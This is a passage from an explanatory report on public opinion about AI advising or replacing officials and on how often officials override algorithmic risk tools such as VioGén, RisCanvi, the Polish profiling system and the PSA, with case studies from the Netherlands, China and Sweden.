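Among people who would allow AI at all, between 69% and 80% wanted a human to supervise it. But nearly two-thirds opposed AI in parole decisions, even though they could have chosen human supervision. In the courtroom experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, adding a judge closed the fairness gap. These results seem to conflict, but the survey let people reject AI altogether, whereas someone who reads about a judge using an algorithm can find the procedure fair and still prefer that the judge not use one.

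Danes also prefer AI in a supporting role, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*. The survey covered 1,300 people, representative of the population by age, gender and region. A third would let AI decide instantly whether they get a building permit, and a fifth would let it diagnose them and prescribe medicine. In both questions, the AI option came with an instant answer, so some people may have chosen it for speed.

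The Danish respondents agreed that AI can be more competent than humans at some tasks, such as issuing speeding tickets or keeping track of new medical treatments, but they still wanted a human to make the final decision. This suggests that they valued human decision-makers for more than accuracy. The university's summary doesn't include the date of the survey or the number of respondents who wanted a human to decide.

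Americans gave a similar answer in March 2026, when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Most (81%) chose a combination of the two, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. The accuracy explanation fits this result better than the Danish one, because a less accurate reader can still catch some of a more accurate reader's mistakes. Quinnipiac didn't ask who should have the final say if the human and the AI disagreed.

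People don't always want AI even as a helper. In October 2025, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries, and only 23% said they would prefer their child to learn with the help of AI rather than from human teachers alone.

### Tax returns and citizenship in Sweden

*Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, reports a survey with an unusually good sample. A research institute at Gothenburg University mailed questionnaires to 3,750 randomly selected residents of Sweden aged 16 to 90, and 1,801 replied between September and December 2024. The table shows how many agreed, totally or to some extent, with statements about computers making decisions instead of civil servants.

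| Statement | Tax returns | Income support | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is appropriate for computers to decide | 77% | 29% | 25% |
| Decisions become more impartial | 79% | 67% | 65% |
| Decisions become more legally secure | 72% | 46% | 36% |
| Decisions take less account of people's situation | 75% | 75% | 76% |

About two-thirds of Swedes thought a computer would decide citizenship cases more impartially, yet only a quarter thought it should decide them. Similarly, in the Belgian experiments on tax audits, giving AI more of the work made the process seem less biased but no fairer overall.

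The last row of the table shows that people expected computers to neglect individual circumstances about equally in all three areas, but accepted this only for tax. So the complaint that software reduces people to numbers may matter only where people think individual circumstances should affect the decision. A tax return is mostly arithmetic, and the Swedish authorities already have much of the data from employers, whereas income support is supposed to depend on a caseworker's individual assessment.

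Familiarity could also explain the difference. Nearly every adult in Sweden files a tax return each year, while few people ever apply for citizenship. Sundberg and colleagues add that trust in the Tax Agency is relatively high.

The survey offered no option in which a computer advises a civil servant, so it can't show how many of the 75% who rejected computer decisions on citizenship would accept them if an official reviewed each one.

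### Giving AI a share of politicians' power

Polls on replacing politicians with AI get far more attention than polls on tax returns, and their results vary a lot. In January 2019, IE University polled 2,500 European adults (World Economic Forum, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, 2019). A quarter said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country (IE University, *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, 2019).

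Two years later, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* put support at 51% among Europeans and 31% among Britons. The question was different from the earlier one, so the results don't show that support had doubled. According to NBC Washington, the 2021 survey asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. That would leave some human members in place, so "replace national MPs" overstates the proposal. The question also combined two proposals, so someone who simply wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes.

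The same poll found 75% support in China and 60% opposition in the United States. If the sample was spread evenly across countries, each had about 250 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The gap between China and the United States is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain smaller differences between countries.

IE University's 2024 survey asked whether people would trust an app that suggests candidates based on a person's political opinions to vote on their behalf. Overall, 21% said yes, but the share was 35% among those aged 18 to 24 and 9% among those over 65. Letting an app cast one's own vote is different from giving AI a seat in parliament, so this isn't evidence of a decline since 2021. The 2025 survey had no question about replacing politicians.

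A more recent American poll asked about a far larger transfer of power, in which most human lawmakers would lose power and an advanced AI system would control the majority of public policy decisions. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives results for 1,496 likely voters under 40, interviewed from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Support was 41%, with 49% opposed and 10% unsure.

Before the proposal, respondents were told that AI has advanced significantly and that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials and politicians, and were asked to suppose that AI continues to improve. They were given no reason to oppose the idea. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, which Rasmussen Reports published under the headline *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. Support was almost as high for letting AI determine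 people's constitutional rights (36%) and control the world's largest militaries (35%). Some respondents were probably expressing frustration with current leaders more than endorsing the proposal.

None of these polls let people give AI a small role. When Haesevoets and colleagues asked people in the UK to divide influence over public decisions, respondents gave AI much less than they gave politicians, citizens or human experts.

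### How the question changes the answer

IE University's 2021 survey also found that a third of Europeans would prefer an algorithm to a civil servant to decide their welfare payments or their visa to work abroad. In the 2024 survey, only 12% wanted full automation for welfare and 10% for visas. People may have become more opposed to automation after they began using chatbots, and the two surveys covered different countries. But in 2021 people had to choose between an algorithm and a civil servant, while in 2024 they could choose AI with supervision, and 46% did so for welfare. A survey that offers only the two extremes counts many of these people as supporters of automation or opponents of AI, although they are neither.

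The word "AI" may also affect people's answers. In late 2024, 77% of Swedes in the survey by Sundberg and colleagues found it appropriate for "computers" to make tax decisions. In IE University's survey from the same year, 41% of Swedes opposed using "AI" to process tax returns, even with human supervision. The samples and answer options differ, so the wording can't explain all of the difference in results. Sundberg and colleagues suspect that asking about AI would have changed their results slightly. They kept "computers" because the survey uses similar questions every year.

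People may rate AI above or below a human, depending on the human. In the 2025 survey by IE University, 90% preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. But in the CPI study covered by CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), almost 40% thought AI would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, and about 31% thought a person would. A boss has lasting power over someone's work, whereas the CPI question was about a single decision and did not specify the person.

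People can also prefer AI to a human without trusting it much. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US adult citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all. For ethical decisions, the figures were 23% and 64%. Someone who distrusts AI but distrusts officials more would be counted as a sceptic in this poll, but as a supporter of AI in a poll that asked which of the two is fairer.

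### Confidence in the doctor

Most surveys report how many people hold a view, but some also examine who holds it. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) analysed answers from 3,915 people in the Netherlands. The respondents belonged to a panel that recruits households by random sampling, which avoids the main weakness of volunteer samples.

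Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. They tended to agree that more automated decision-making in healthcare will be risky (4.82), and to disagree that it will be helpful (3.51) or fairer (3.10). Confidence in physicians was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, which seems to support the idea that a competent human makes an automated process legitimate.

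Confidence in physicians was only weakly associated with the perceived fairness of automation. People whose confidence was one standard deviation higher rated fairness 0.115 standard deviations higher, or about 0.17 points. The associations with using chatbots for health information (0.083) and familiarity with AI (0.081) were somewhat smaller. Familiarity with AI predicted perceived helpfulness more strongly than confidence in physicians did (0.184 compared with 0.122).

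The question about physicians was also narrow. Respondents said how confident they were that physicians can tell content created by AI from content created by humans. Westerbeek and colleagues treat this as a proxy for meaningful human oversight, but a doctor who uses a diagnostic system already knows that the advice comes from AI and needs to spot when it is wrong. People who trust institutions in general may also give higher ratings to both doctors and automation.

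This was the first of six planned survey waves. If later waves ask the same people again, researchers can check whether those who gain confidence in doctors also come to see automation as fairer. That would be better evidence than a single survey, though not as good as an experiment.

### Changes over time and between countries

IE University writes new survey questions each year, so its results from 2019 to 2025 don't form a trend. The market research company Ipsos repeats its questions, so its surveys can track changes in opinion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, reports results from Ipsos's 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In that survey, 59% thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%.

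These are views about AI products in general. The public opinion chapter of the AI Index has no question on whether AI should be allowed to advise an official or decide in the official's place, and the two trends are weak evidence of how opinion on that is changing.

In the Ipsos survey, the share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore, with a global average of 54%. These figures depend on the wording of the question. When the Pew Research Center asked in spring 2025 about regulating AI "effectively", 44% of Americans trusted their government to do so, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey.

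Opinion also differs greatly between countries. In IE University's 2024 survey, 80% of Britons opposed AI in parole decisions, compared with 44% of Romanians. Trust in government doesn't explain such differences very well. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), based on a 2025 survey of its member countries, found that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic than others.

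The OECD asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would meet six expectations, such as lower costs and fair treatment. On average, 35% were confident about none of them, compared with 40% among people who feel they may face discrimination. Groups with more reason to expect bias did not favour machines more than others did, which Newman and colleagues also found. People who expect discrimination may doubt that a government they distrust would choose a fair system or use it fairly.

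### What people know about the human's work

One of the six expectations in the OECD survey was that agencies would "maintain human oversight and final decision-making authority in critical areas". 37% of people were confident of this and 36% were not. They were asked what they expect, so the result doesn't measure how many want a human to decide. But many already doubt that a human will keep the final say, even before being told how seldom officials might use it.

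Answers to the question can't show whether people notice minimal review. An official who approves every recommendation unread still has final authority, so a respondent could be rightly confident about that authority but wrongly assume that the official reads the recommendations. IE University's phrase "some human supervision" has the same problem, because one person may imagine an official who reads every file and another may imagine someone who checks once a month.

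Most people probably don't know how closely officials review AI advice, because many don't know that their government automates anything. In the Swedish survey, 77% were unaware that computers make some public decisions. In IE University's 2024 survey, 61% were unaware that their government uses AI to deliver public services, ranging from 33% in Romania to 79% in Germany.

People seem to want this information. *Citizens want the benefits of AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a study in which the public wanted more insight into how governments use AI. In the Ipsos survey, 79% said companies should have to disclose their use of AI. In IE University's 2024 survey, 86.5% of Europeans wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for the six decisions in the table above. People can know that an agency uses AI, however, without knowing what its staff do with the advice.

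A survey could ask people to guess how many of every 100 AI recommendations an official changes, then tell a random half of them the true number and ask everyone whether the arrangement is acceptable. If people guess 30 and the true number is 2, their approval of "human supervision" rests partly on a mistake. Comparing the two halves would show how much approval drops when people learn the true number.

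## How often officials override AI advice in use, and how the public has reacted

Researchers don't know how often officials override the advice of most public AI systems, because agencies rarely publish this figure. The available figures come from audits, academic research and remarks by officials. In three European systems, staff changed at most about 5% of recommendations. American judges override risk scores much more often.

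### Override rates in four systems

Job centres in Poland used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the software gave each piece of information about a person between 0 and 8 points and used the total to assign a profile. Clerks had the final say and had to justify their decision only if they changed the profile, which they did in fewer than 4% of cases.

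Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is to suffer it again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, is the most detailed outside account. An officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present, and the system returns one of five risk levels, which determines the police protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. They kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, a figure Eticas took from a 2014 publication.

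Officials were still giving the figure of about 95% a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation that appeared in The Star. That figure is for the old version of the system. Police have used VioGén-2 since October 2024 and a new protocol since July 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025), and there seems to be no public override rate for either.

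Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Staff interview each inmate and enter risk factors, and the program returns a risk level of low, medium or high. About 100 of the 750 people who work with it every day are "validators", who decide whether that level fits the information entered. An official of the Catalan justice department says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' level matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This figure measures agreement only on the risk level, and parole decisions can go against the rating in either direction.

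In the United States, many courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on nine factors, when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the only randomised field trial of such a tool in courts. Judges who received the PSA's recommendation followed it 70% of the time.

| System | What counts as an override | Override rate | Basis of the figure |
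|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Clerk assigns a different profile | Under 4% | Research on the 2014–2019 system |
| VioGén | Officer raises the risk level | About 5% | 2014 publication; officials in 2024 |
| RisCanvi | Validator sets a different risk level | 5% or less | One official's estimate |
| PSA | Judge departs from the recommendation | About 30% | Field trial with 1,891 cases |

### Human influence that the rate misses

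A clerk can use a good deal of discretion without adding to the override rate. According to HIIG, some Polish clerks treated the computer as the real decision-maker, but others adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted. Clerks entered most of the answers themselves, so they could sometimes change them until the software produced the desired profile, which would not count as an override.

In VioGén, too, an officer who doubts a woman's account can lower the risk score by leaving an indicator unmarked, although the rules forbid lowering it afterwards. An officer who agrees with the score may therefore be agreeing partly with their own answers.

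The ban on lowering scores also makes VioGén's override rate hard to compare with the others. If the system got 10% of cases wrong, half too high and half too low, an officer who caught every error could correct only the scores that were too low, and would override 5% of cases.

Agreement also does not show that the advice changed anyone's mind. In 2021, 87% of VioGén's active cases were at the two lowest of the five risk levels. Two people assigning levels at random in that year's proportions would agree about 39% of the time. An agreement rate of 95% is much too high to be chance, but officers might have reached many of the same conclusions from the same evidence without the software.

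To measure influence, researchers need to know what officials would have decided without the advice. In a laboratory study described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people made a prediction, saw an algorithm's advice and could then revise their answer, which they did in only 7% of cases. In the PSA trial, judges saw the score in some cases but not in a comparison group. The rates of both kinds of error, releasing people who reoffend and restricting people who would not have reoffended, did not differ significantly between the groups. So judges can follow advice most of the time without it much affecting how well they decide.

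### Careful and inattentive reviewers

Poland's override rate of "under 4%" doesn't show whether officials reviewed the advice carefully. If the advice is right in 98 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer who corrects only the errors changes two recommendations, and an inattentive reviewer changes none, so both have rates under 4%. A reviewer who changes two recommendations at random has the same override rate as the careful one but makes the results worse.

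| Reviewer | Changes per 100 cases | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error and nothing else | 2 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 2 |
| Changes two files at random | 2 | 3.9 |

Small samples make the problem worse because errors aren't spread evenly. If each recommendation has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 13% of batches of 100 contain no errors, and a perfect reviewer would change nothing in them.

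An agency could find out which reviewers read the files by planting errors. It would add, say, 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong to the normal workload, and stop any that the reviewer approves before they affect anybody. A reviewer who is reading the files might catch 40 of them rather than two. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens.

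Agencies could also have a second expert decide a random sample of cases without seeing the advice. If the second expert also disagrees with the software in most of the cases the first reviewer overrode, those overrides probably corrected real errors. Data on time and workload would also help. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on VioGén's score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If the score was no more accurate in those months, officers were probably checking it less, although the pandemic may also have changed the cases.

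Later outcomes are a less reliable guide than they seem. A 2014 report on RisCanvi found that the tool had rated 77% of those who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. More than four in five of its medium and high ratings went to people who did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 410 of every 1,000 ratings did not match what the person later did. Validators who change 5% of ratings change 50 of every 1,000, so about 360 mismatches would remain even if every change were right.

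This doesn't prove that the validators are careless, because nobody can know in advance which inmates will reoffend, and a medium rating isn't a prediction that someone will. The prison service has also updated RisCanvi since that report. But the tool still has flaws that an attentive reviewer might notice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites a 2024 external audit that found that the tool missed many reoffenders and had different false alarm rates for Spaniards and foreigners.

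VioGén's worst failures are also easy to misread. A judicial review examined 98 cases in which a man killed a woman whom the system had assessed, and 55 of the women had been at the two lowest risk levels. That is over half, but far more than half of all women in the system are at those levels. If the 2021 proportions are typical, men killed women at the higher levels at about five times the rate. The score is therefore informative, even though women with high scores got more protection, which should have narrowed the difference. An officer who accepts a low score is usually right, which makes the exceptions hard to spot.

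American judges override AI advice often enough for researchers to study which cases they change. In Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A separate study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm they overruled. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The two groups noticed different things in a file, which a count of overrides would not show.

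*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an experiment in which MTurk workers used a risk score to make predictions about defendants and loan applicants. The score usually made their predictions more accurate, but they could not tell how accurate it was and did not rely on it more when it performed better. Experienced judges may do better than these laypeople.

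### Following advice that discriminates

A reviewer who checks the advice should override bad advice more often than good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers do this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany between June and August 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

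The applicants were members of the public, 528 of whom had earlier that year done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, while others got recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The instructions included an explicit warning that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

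The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Even when a system clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, even though the overseers had been warned, had full authority and often ignored the advice.

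Money may explain part of the result. The generic system predicted performance slightly better in the researchers' tests, so a professional who cared only about pay had some reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's interests and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

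The override rate in this experiment was close to half, about ten times the rate in the Spanish and Catalan systems. Participants had no backlog, no superior to answer to and no justification to write. An agency that wants its staff to question the software might learn more from these differences in working conditions than from more training on bias. But the professionals overrode freely and the outcomes were still discriminatory, so a higher override rate alone would not be enough to prevent discrimination.

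### Reactions in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

Low override rates have not caused much public anger by themselves. Poland's profiling tool drew no significant public attention, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, although clerks almost always accepted its advice. One possible reason, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, is that officials presented profiling as a technical and scientific improvement, which helped to hide a change in people's social rights.

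The objections came mainly from institutions. Poland's data protection authority, its ombudsman, civil society groups and trade unions complained about missing safeguards and the vague scope of the data. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the rules on personal data were set by ministerial regulation instead of statute, and the government withdrew the system the following year. Clerks rarely used their final say, but that was not why the system ended. Jobseekers were often confused, and HIIG reports that many saw their profile as a barrier to help and tried to game the questions.

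In Spain, Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence, to interview women whose cases had gone through VioGén. In Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80% of the women reported problems with the system, and 35% knew their own risk score. The sample was not representative, as Eticas acknowledges in a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A woman who doesn't know her score can't tell whether the officer agreed with it, so the interviews don't show whether the officer's final say reassured anyone.

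AlgorithmWatch reports that Catalan inmates would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR, the ban on automated decisions, "has a big hole for these cases". The ban does not apply if a person validates the result, even if that person agrees with the algorithm 95% of the time.

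### Human involvement in China's Health Code

In China, telling people that officials had been involved in a decision made it seem less legitimate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Health Code app gave people a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could mean quarantine. An algorithm assessed risk, and officials could use their discretion to intervene in individual cases.

*Power in the Loop*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, examines how people judged quarantine decisions when the system went wrong. Respondents considered situations where they were confident that they posed no risk, and the final decision came either from a big-data model alone or from an algorithm and human officials together. Respondents were significantly less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials were involved, even after the researchers adjusted for trust in local and central government.

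Groups also differed in which version they considered more legitimate:

- Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were significantly more likely than others to prefer the fully automated version. Household registration, or *hukou*, classes every Chinese citizen as rural or urban and affects access to schools and welfare.
- Members of the Communist Party were more likely than others to prefer the version with human involvement.

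The paper's explanation is that disadvantaged people expect officials to treat them worse, while party members have connections that make an official's discretion useful to them. The suspicion of officials described earlier closely follows social status here. People had some reason to be suspicious. The Zhengzhou officials who tampered with residents' codes in June 2022 turned more than 1,300 of them red, many belonging to bank customers trying to recover frozen deposits.

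But suspicion isn't the only possible reason for the overall result. Respondents here were sure that the decision was mistaken, whereas in most of the experiments that found a benefit from human involvement, nothing had visibly gone wrong. People may judge an official who reviews a healthy person's quarantine and lets it stand more harshly than a machine that makes the same mistake, because a human reviewer is supposed to catch such errors. If so, giving a human the final say could raise perceived legitimacy before a mistake and lower it afterwards, in a democracy as well as in China.

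The group differences support suspicion as the explanation, since an uncorrected mistake should annoy everybody about equally. But they don't settle the matter, because party members may prefer an official in the expectation of getting their own mistaken code corrected, which is a view about errors as much as about bias.

The researchers also measure legitimacy in an unusual way, by people's willingness to express discontent with a decision, which in China depends partly on what is safe to say. If people were afraid to criticise officials, the human version would have looked better than they really thought it was, and the true loss of legitimacy could be larger. But complaining about a local official may feel safer than complaining about a national system, and that would exaggerate the loss.

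The study is known only from its abstract, which gives no sample size, fieldwork dates or effect sizes and doesn't say whether respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions. The paper attributes the result to authoritarian government but has no comparison country. Testing that explanation would require asking people in a democracy about the same mistaken quarantine. It is unclear whether disadvantaged groups in democracies react the same way, since Newman and colleagues found no significant group differences and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found one among Black liberals.

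### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly in the 2010s. It ordered many to repay everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to examine, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

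Officials had the final say in this affair but lacked the information to use it well. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, a civil servant reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores but was not told why the model had flagged them.

Parents objected to being treated as criminals, to ruinous debts and to an authority that wouldn't listen or explain itself. Many also objected to discrimination. The public argument was about officials, ministers, judges and a harsh law at least as much as about software. Human involvement didn't reassure people, because humans had sent the letters and refused the appeals. The parents wanted officials who used their discretion in parents' favour, rather than full automation.

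The inquiries, press coverage and parents' testimony show how serious the harm was, but not how the Dutch public judges officials who use risk scores. The election two months after the resignation is also a poor guide to public opinion on this, since the prime minister's party won it. The affair fits the Dutch experiment by Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, in which participants assigned an organisation no less responsibility when an algorithm had discriminated.

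### The Swedish prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used AI services, including ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite.

Critics objected to his use of chatbots, although nobody suggested that the chatbots had the final say. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* mocked him in an editorial. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told another paper, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," and warned that relying on AI for simple matters can lead to overconfidence. Other researchers worried that sensitive information could reach the companies that run the services. His spokesman replied that no such information went into them and that he used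 them only for rough guidance.

Dignum's complaint is about input legitimacy, since a chatbot's suggestions come from a company that Swedes did not elect. The complaint about sensitive information is different, and a secure government system could resolve it even if the prime minister relied on the advice just as much.

These reactions all came from commentators and experts, whom journalists often approach because they are likely to be critical, so they don't show what most Swedes thought. The survey by Sundberg and colleagues had finished eight months earlier and asked about computers replacing civil servants, not about chatbots advising politicians. A pollster could ask whether people mind a prime minister consulting a chatbot, and whether they would mind less if he usually rejected its suggestions. But nobody could tell respondents how often he rejects them, because a private conversation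 with a chatbot leaves no public record of the advice to compare with the decision.
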